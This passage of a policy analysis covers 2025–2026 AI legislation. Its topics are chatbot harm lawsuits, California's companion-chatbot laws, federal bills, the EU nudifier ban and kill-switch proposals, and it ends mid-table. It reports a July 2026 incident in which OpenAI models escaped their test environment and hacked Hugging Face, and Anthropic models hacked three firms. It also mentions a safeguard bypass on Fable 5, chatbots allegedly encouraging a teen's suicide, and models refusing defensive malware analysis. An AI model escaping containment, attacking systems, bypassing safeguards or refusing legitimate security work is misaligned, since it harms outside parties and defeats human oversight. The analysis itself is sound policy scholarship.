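Some of the parents who spoke against the federal block on state AI laws had already sued AI companies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The California Legislature's bill analysis *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarizes both complaints. Garcia alleges that a chatbot designed to imitate a human relationship drew her son into sexualized conversations. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from asking his family for help. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death. On September 16,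 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley.

A second scandal began around the turn of 2026, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized images of real people. Both scandals led to laws that each cover only one kind of harm from one kind of product.

### Two California bills and one veto

State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, on January 30, 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* shows that the legislature finished work on it on September 11, sixteen days after the Raines sued. GovBuddy records final votes of 59–1 in the Assembly and 33–3 in the Senate. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13. New York had regulated companion chatbots earlier that year, but SB 243 was the first such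 law with protections specific to young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Since January 2026, operators have had these duties:

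- They must say that the chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might think it human.
- They must have, and publish, a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis line.
- If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

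From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require operators to find out users' ages, so the rules for minors apply only when an operator already knows that a user is a minor.

CalMatters (2025) reported that two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, had supported SB 243 but turned against it after amendments they thought conceded too much to the industry. They backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, engaging in sexual exchanges, or flattering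 a child at the expense of facts or safety.

The argument over AB 1064 was mostly about the words "foreseeably capable". A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association pointed out that a general-purpose model can produce almost any kind of answer, and that ordinary advice on healthy eating might encourage a teenager's undisclosed eating disorder. It thought companies could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18. Newsom agreed. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064 because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

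The objection was valid but incomplete, because the bill left companies an alternative. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it remembered the user's preferences, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a dialogue on personal matters, so a company could have offered minors a version that lacked one of those features. Such a version was close to what the bill's supporters wanted, since they blamed the deaths on design choices that simulate intimacy.

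### Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026. Common Sense Media first tried to bypass the legislature by joining with OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the process, and the two partners dropped the measure, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then wrote SB 1119, named Adam's Law. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, along with twelve other bills to protect children online. A photograph in the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding a picture of her son at an event that day.

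Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children* lists the law's requirements, which go well beyond those of SB 243:

- Operators must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed companion chatbot before releasing it.
- They must learn a user's age bracket from a signal that an earlier California law requires.
- They must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.
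- For minors, time limits, limited memory and silenced notifications are the default, and only a parent can change them.
- Independent auditors must check compliance and send their findings to the state attorney general, who also oversees a system for reporting incidents.
- Families can sue over several kinds of violation.

The new law also replaced the test that had caused AB 1064 to fail. A company is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against a list of harmful outputs, so it does not have to show that its chatbot could never produce one. This change answered the main objection to the earlier bill, and OpenAI supported the new law, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. The more controversial bill that day restricted social media for children under 16.

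SB 53 was a much weaker version of SB 1047, but the new version of AB 1064 kept much of the original's list of harmful outputs and added audits.

### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, weeks after the parents' testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously the following April, as parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). Several other bills have advanced since, but none of the bills in the table had become law by mid-November 2026.

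| Bill | What it would do | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors; make chatbots disclose that they are not human or licensed professionals; punish companies whose chatbots engage minors in sexual conduct or urge them to harm themselves | Senate Judiciary Committee, April 30, 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, and parental controls that extend to chatbots | Passed the House 267–117, June 29, 2026 |
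| SAFE KIDS Act | Set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control for chatbots | Introduced in the Senate, June 23, 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) | Let people sue over AI-made intimate images of them | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |

The House and Senate disagree about how strict the rules should be. The KIDS Act calls for platforms to adopt reasonable policies, while a rival Senate bill would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms such as depression and eating disorders. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a compromise that won over the House committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, by letting states pass stricter laws. Several senators opposed the bill anyway. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, including one on chatbots. This set up a clash with the House package, which some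 senators had called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Free-speech and privacy groups object to both approaches. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that under the KIDS Act, platforms trying to avoid liability would collect identity documents or scan faces to learn who is a teenager. The same objection applies to any strict ban on companions for minors, because the ban cannot work unless someone establishes who is a minor. Critics of the GUARD Act also called its language too broad (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

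The DEFIANCE Act has stalled in the House. On November 17, Paris Hilton joined other advocates at a press conference urging a vote on it (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Supporters of child safety rules were then looking to the annual defense bill. Senators had put a measure in their draft that is not mainly about AI and would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it.

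### Grok and the European ban

Users of Musk's social network X could ask Grok to turn a photograph of a real person, usually a woman, into a sexualized image. The practice spread in early January 2026, and governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. British ministers promised to bring into force a law Parliament had already passed that made it a crime to create such images. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

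The European Union responded through a bill already in progress for a different purpose. On November 19, 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act meant to reduce the burden on business. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked to add a ban on "nudifier" systems to the package. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that, after global outrage over Grok, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on May 7 to include the ban. The regulation came into force on July 27, and the ban has applied since December 2 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

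The ban covers child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate images made without the person's consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it forbids selling AI systems made for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures against such use. A ban limited to apps built for undressing people would not have covered Grok, the general-purpose chatbot that caused the outrage. Under the EU rule, as under Adam's Law, a company is judged by the precautions it took.

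The same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. For uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control, the start date moved back sixteen months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is August 2, 2028.

The Commission had proposed this delay before the outrage over Grok, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The Parliament's amendments replaced the Commission's more flexible timetable with fixed dates, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* presents as a way to give companies legal certainty. The postponement did not change the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission began to enforce in August.

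But the ban and the delay probably helped each other pass. Lawmakers in effect had to pass the package before August 2, or the high-risk duties would have started with the standards unfinished. They published the regulation nine days before that date, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The ban therefore became law about six months after the scandal, whereas the AI Act had taken more than three years. In turn, members who disliked the delay could not reject the final package without also rejecting the ban. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, presented the extra time and the ban as parts of one bargain that preserved the Act's "architecture" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). It is unclear whether the delay needed any votes the ban may have brought it.

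### Why some of these laws came quickly

The chatbot deaths don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. They happened one at a time, in different places, and the public learned of them months later through lawsuits. But the lawsuits had much of the effect of a sudden disaster, because they named a victim and a product and quoted the conversations, so people could read what the chatbot had written. OpenAI could dispute legal responsibility for a death, but it could not seriously claim that the product was another company's. Grok's images were also easy to trace to a product, since they appeared publicly on X with the tool's name attached.

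The parents were also hard to attack. Opponents of SB 1047 could portray its sponsors as preoccupied with doom, but the Raines had made no earlier predictions and were describing what had already happened to their own family. The remedies were also easy to explain: a chatbot should alert a parent when a child is in danger, and nobody should sell software that undresses people without their consent.

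Few companies wanted to oppose such rules openly, so they concentrated on the wording. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state bills to exempt some of their key products. The public can follow a debate about whether to protect children, but hardly anyone outside the legislature follows one about how to define a companion chatbot.

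These advantages alone do not explain the speed, because Congress had them too. It heard from the same parents, and the GUARD Act's main rule, no AI companions for minors, can be stated in a few words. California moved faster partly because SB 243 had been introduced seven months before the Raines sued, and Europe because its omnibus had a deadline. In Congress, the House and Senate were working on competing texts, with no deadline for choosing between them.

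### A first step or a substitute?

Some critics think even these narrow laws go too far. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) calls them the latest case of a reflex to "protect the children" from each new technology. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and objects that many copy age checks and blanket bans from social media laws that did not work. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law includes some of all three, so her criticism applies more to the GUARD Act's ban.

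People who want rules for advanced AI in general worry instead that a narrow law may satisfy the public and leave larger dangers unaddressed. Newsom's veto message supports this concern, because he cited SB 243, the weaker bill, as evidence that he was already dealing with the problem. That is one of the ways Kingdon thought a window closes. Congressional attention is also limited, and Hawley's subcommittee has spent much of the past two years on harm to children online. Leicht has warned that the first AI shock may concern the wrong harm, and a law on self-harm content would not stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

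California's experience suggests that such substitution need not last. Adam's Law came eleven months after the veto and was far stronger than SB 243. SB 243, the chatbot bill, also did not displace SB 53, the bill on catastrophic risks, which Newsom signed two weeks earlier. Europe is a better example for the skeptics, because the same text that banned one abuse delayed protection against many others, although the delay was proposed before the ban.

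The opposite claim is that narrow laws prepare the way for broad ones, partly by creating tools that broad laws could use. Adam's Law requires risk assessments before release, incident reports and independent audits, much as safety advocates wanted for the most capable models. Officials will learn to run such a system, and companies will get used to it. But the skills carry over only in part, since an auditor who checks how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager learns little about testing whether a model would help with weapons.

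Politicians who take up child safety may also go on to support broader rules. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley called for making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, against the wishes of much of his party (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). That month he and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026)). But the two senators had proposed licensing advanced AI models in 2023, before either family sued, so the chatbot cases did not lead them to support broader rules. Better evidence would be legislators who had shown no interest in AI before the chatbot bills and then voted for broader rules.

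It is too early to know whether these laws will build enforcement capacity. The EU ban began to apply only in December 2026, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will not start receiving annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027.

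## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The laws on chatbots and deepfakes followed harms that almost anyone could picture. People who wanted rules for the most capable AI models had no comparable case until July 2026, when OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Members of Congress introduced three bills on advanced models in the week OpenAI admitted the breach, but none had passed by the November election. The White House obtained voluntary promises from the companies ten weeks after the admission.

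### The June order and the export controls

The Trump administration had begun to change its approach before the incident. In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that alarmed security officials and financial regulators (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Trump planned to sign an order on such models in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because technology executives objected. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

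On June 2 he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a voluntary review:

- Officials would run classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
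- A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory license or permit for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, that major developers could decline to take part, and that the work had to be funded from existing budgets. Unlike Biden's revoked order, this one dealt only with what people might do with a model, not the danger of a model evading human control.

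Ten days later, on June 12, the government acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a license. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no way to separate foreign nationals from other users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the directive gave no details but seemed to be based on a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the flaws it revealed minor. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law.

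According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the warning had reportedly come from Amazon's chief executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily. A Commerce official later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that export law covered the case. Export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, and someone who types questions into a model never receives the model itself.

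Commerce restored Mythos to about 100 vetted organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk the government switching off its products. At the White House's request, OpenAI agreed to hold back its new GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks, and it released them widely on July 9.

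These interventions had already given members of Congress a reason to legislate. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest AI, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, said the requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself".

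CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, tested GPT-5.6 before its public release, and its director, Chris Fall, joined the talks with Anthropic. But the June order had given the central decision to the NSA and listed CAISI's parent agency only among the bodies to consult. Fall left in July after three months in the job. That month Bloomberg reported that the administration was also considering a new independent regulator for AI models, based on the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers.

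### The disclosures of July 16, 21 and 27

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. It suspected a leading AI company but did not know which. On July 21 OpenAI said that its models were responsible, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards for the test. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27.

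According to Fortune (2026), executives at other companies pressed OpenAI for a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. It said a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

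The break-in comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than the release of ChatGPT did. It was sudden, nobody had reported anything like it before, it did real harm, and most officials learned of it when the public did. But it was weak as a story about victims, because the harm fell on one technology company, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". Neither company called for regulation. Senators who took up the chatbot deaths had the support of bereaved parents, but nobody harmed in this case was asking Congress for a law.

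It was also unclear whether existing law required anyone to report the incident, though Hugging Face did report it to law enforcement. Nobody had died or been injured, so SB 53 may not have applied, and the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks was still unfinished.

### Which bills were ready

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the first bill on the day of OpenAI's admission, but the timing was a coincidence. He had already shown his plans to reporters, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), and had made AI a theme of his re-election campaign. His package, described in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), also covered data centers, job losses and sexual images of children. Its main measure on advanced AI, the Secure AI Development Act, would require the most capable models to go through a secure government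 testing environment before release. It would also create a voluntary incident-reporting system modeled on aviation's.

The bill's official purpose, improving how the government tracks AI incidents and risks, matches word for word that of a bill Warner and the Republican Thom Tillis introduced in 2024 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In his speech prepared for July 21, Warner said that the worst security failures come when "we recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis".

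Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system might cause catastrophic harm, starting with milder steps such as limiting access. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve records for investigators. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

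Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to the incident, but they probably did not write it in two days. Four advocacy groups were ready to endorse it, and Lieu also cited the Anthropic models that Commerce had restricted in June as a reason for the bill. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and companies with at least $500 million in revenue from them. The $100 million threshold and the bill's shutdown requirement resemble those in SB 1047.

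The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, had the clearest origins before the incident, because its June 4 draft already included twice-yearly outside audits of the largest developers. Industry and safety groups had been criticizing the draft for seven weeks, and the incident gave its sponsors an argument for it.

| Proposal | Main idea | What existed before July 21 | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
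| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Compulsory testing before release; voluntary incident reports | Finished text; a 2024 bill with the same purpose | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Shutdown ability, which the government can order companies to use | Shutdown duty and cost threshold in SB 1047 | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Disclosure, outside audits, incident reports, emergency suspension | Draft of June 4 | Introduced in the House; being rewritten |
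| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, September) | Shutdown ability, which companies alone control | Shutdown duty in SB 1047 | Blocked by one senator |

Only part of this would have applied to the July incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing the models internally. The review in the June order is for models that a developer is about to share, and Warner's tests would also come before release. Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover a company's internal use of its own models and is therefore "fundamentally limited".

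### Pacing the Frontier and the call for an inquiry

On July 28, AI company employees published a statement known as "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down later to "buy time" for security measures and oversight, but did not ask for a pause.

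This request was easier to agree to than the 2023 call for a six-month pause because it committed a government only to research and diplomacy. It also came from people whose employers compete with each other and stood to lose from any slowdown. But the statement conflicted with the administration's aim of outpacing China and contained no bill text for a member of Congress to introduce.

Three days later, a group of watchdog organizations and experts wrote to Congress asking for an investigation. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1. In the letter, he called the test that led to the attack and OpenAI's handling of it "reckless" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

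Hugging Face had investigated the attack with an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models refused to analyze hostile code, a task that closely resembles writing it. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. On July 27, Nvidia, Microsoft and others formed an alliance to build open security tools and cited the incident as evidence that such tools were needed. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead. He thought a state that did so would be obliged to defend companies, because "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

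### A warning shot or an advertisement?

Kahn and Forlini report that before July, some security experts had said only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would persuade politicians to act. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, thought the Hugging Face case should be enough to make people take loss of control seriously. No human had directed or intended the attack, and it did harm outside the laboratory. Wallich called it "a clear warning shot" about a danger that people had often dismissed as science fiction. Others in this camp wanted far more than a testing law, including Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

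Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, drew almost the opposite conclusion in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). She accepts that the incident was real and not staged, but objects to how OpenAI described it. The company had lowered its own safeguards and built a test environment that failed, yet it portrayed its models as too capable to contain. She thinks the apology "doubles as an advertisement", useful to a company that was about to sell shares. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself.

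Klonick argues that this account leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy, because a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful. The break-in revealed a company that had disabled its own protections, had no outside overseer, and faced no clear liability to the company its models had attacked. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how laboratories contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to others. She adds that a poor choice now would be hard to undo, citing website cookie notices, which survive although few people think they work.

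The evidence favors Klonick on the cause of the incident. Anthropic's three break-ins also began with an ordinary mistake about an internet connection. But the break-ins weaken her suggestion that the companies are simply "ordinary firms that cut corners". When an ordinary firm makes a security mistake, its products do not get out and attack someone else's. Models from two laboratories did so within one summer, which would be alarming even if neither company had ever boasted about its models.

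The two camps disagree about whether a careful laboratory could have contained the models. If it could, audits and security standards deal with most of the problem. If the next models can escape careful containment too, governments may need the power to slow development, as the 1,100 employees suggested. The July incident can't settle this because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards.

Her criticism of the kill switch is strong. A switch is useful only after someone notices a problem, and in July the victim was the first company to report one publicly. But the Lieu–Moran bill also contained incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act contained audits, so Congress already had much of her agenda before it. Her fear that lawmakers would pick out the dramatic part came true in September, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought forward a bill that he described as basically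 saying an advanced model "has got to have a kill switch".

People who want less regulation had another reason for suspicion. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain complicated rules that only the largest companies could follow. The Lieu–Moran bill partly addresses that charge because its revenue threshold would exempt startups.

### Why Congress passed nothing before the election

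In 1962 Congress went from the first newspaper story about thalidomide to a signed law in 87 days. In 2026 it had 105 days between OpenAI's admission and the November 3 election, but it spent part of that time in summer recess and much of the rest campaigning. In mid-September the Associated Press asked members about AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work, including the budget, and said, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and by that standard the break-in had not been one.

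Industry opposition had weakened SB 1047 and SB 53, but it was not the main obstacle this time. On September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Three days later Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the warnings were meeting "political intransigence in Washington".

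Members of Congress disagreed about what to pass. Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but views varied widely within each party, according to Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*. Besides the July bills, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill covering national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. Kennedy wanted a shutdown switch that the government could not control, while Lieu and Moran wanted one that it could order a company to use. By September Congress had at least six alternatives, and Kingdon listed the lack of a single agreed alternative among the reasons that windows close.

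One attempt to settle on a text had better prospects because Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who controls the Senate's schedule. Semafor made the talks public on September 10, and its sources called the bill the only realistic chance before the election. LaCasse writes that the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. By then the Hugging Face incident was seven weeks old, and the researcher's warning had replaced it as the main source of alarm. On September 16 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the chance to act before the election "essentially shut".

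That day Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate advance a bill without committee review or debate unless a member objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

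Paul objected to loose wording, which negotiators could have fixed with a threshold like the one in the Lieu–Moran bill, but unanimous consent gave them no chance to. The agenda window was wide open in September, but Congress had no text ready for a decision.

California again moved faster, and Newsom had signed two more AI bills by mid-September. One, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither contains a shutdown requirement.

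### The White House accord

Trump could act without a vote, and his officials had been negotiating with the companies since June. The *Financial Times* reported that by July 1 they were in advanced talks on voluntary standards for new models. Later that month the White House sent the companies a draft of the framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. On August 4 five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to object to the administration's "ad hoc, case-by-case regulation", according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

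On September 29 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and an executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House set deadlines on December 3 for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

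These promises are closer to Klonick's list than to a kill switch, since they concern how the companies run themselves. They may also cover the internal testing that the June order left out. But they are voluntary, so a company that breaks its word will face embarrassment but no fine. The deadlines are also oddly timed, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before anyone has to specify the minimum standards the auditors should check.

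The companies had reasons to agree. Several of their leaders were asking for common rules, and an accord with the president carried less risk for them than a statute with daily fines. They had also seen in June that the Commerce Department could take a product off the market in an evening. That threat gave the administration leverage that no senator had, though no document shows that it influenced the signing.

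The accord may also have made a law less urgent. Members who were reluctant to vote on AI could now say that the companies had accepted outside auditors. But Kennedy and Paul had reached their deadlock two weeks earlier, so this cannot explain why nothing passed before the accord. The accord does not bind the next president, who could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

### After the election

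Democrats won both chambers in November but do not take control until January. None of the bills in the table has become law, and any that do not pass by then will lapse. Kennedy had told Semafor that an AI bill was impossible before the election and probably impossible in the lame-duck session after it. Trahan's November outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep stricter laws, seems aimed at the new majority.

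The annual defense bill could still include a smaller measure. The House version, which passed 216 to 212 in July, would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers. The program would not apply to a private laboratory testing its own models.

House Democrats had begun preparing for a majority before they won one. Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois want a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which could force OpenAI to hand over records the public has not seen. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to the idea. Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI are the most likely to resist, because they would have to share their authority. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's proposal for new cybersecurity committees met the same resistance.

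## Who is believed and which framing works: experiments and polls

By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had heard warnings about AI from company executives, bereaved parents and researchers who had quit their jobs. Some talked about children, others about jobs, China or human survival. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a speaker puts first. Researchers have tested how frames affect legislators and the public, but have tested the effect of the speaker much less.

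### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (Schiff and Schiff 2024). They worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank, which gave them a natural reason to write. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to an online seminar.

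- Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after an error by facial recognition software, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China.
- Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet.
- A control message only introduced the think tank and linked to its website.

The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control message, and expert information did about equally well. In both parties, messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as messages about the economy and geopolitics. Legislators from states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond.

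A click doesn't commit a legislator to anything, so the experiment is evidence about getting onto the agenda, not about winning votes. Stories can even undermine support at that later stage, as *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found with state legislators and childcare policies. The experiment's timing also matters, because few legislators had a settled opinion on AI in 2021 and almost any introduction to the subject was useful to them.

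### Does public attention reach Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether, from 2017 to 2019, members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Using lists of keywords, he sorted the tweets and articles by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

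Members of Congress together sent an average of 6.66 tweets about AI per week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), they sent 1.49 more, or 22.4 percent above that average. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets when public attention rises | Change | p-value |
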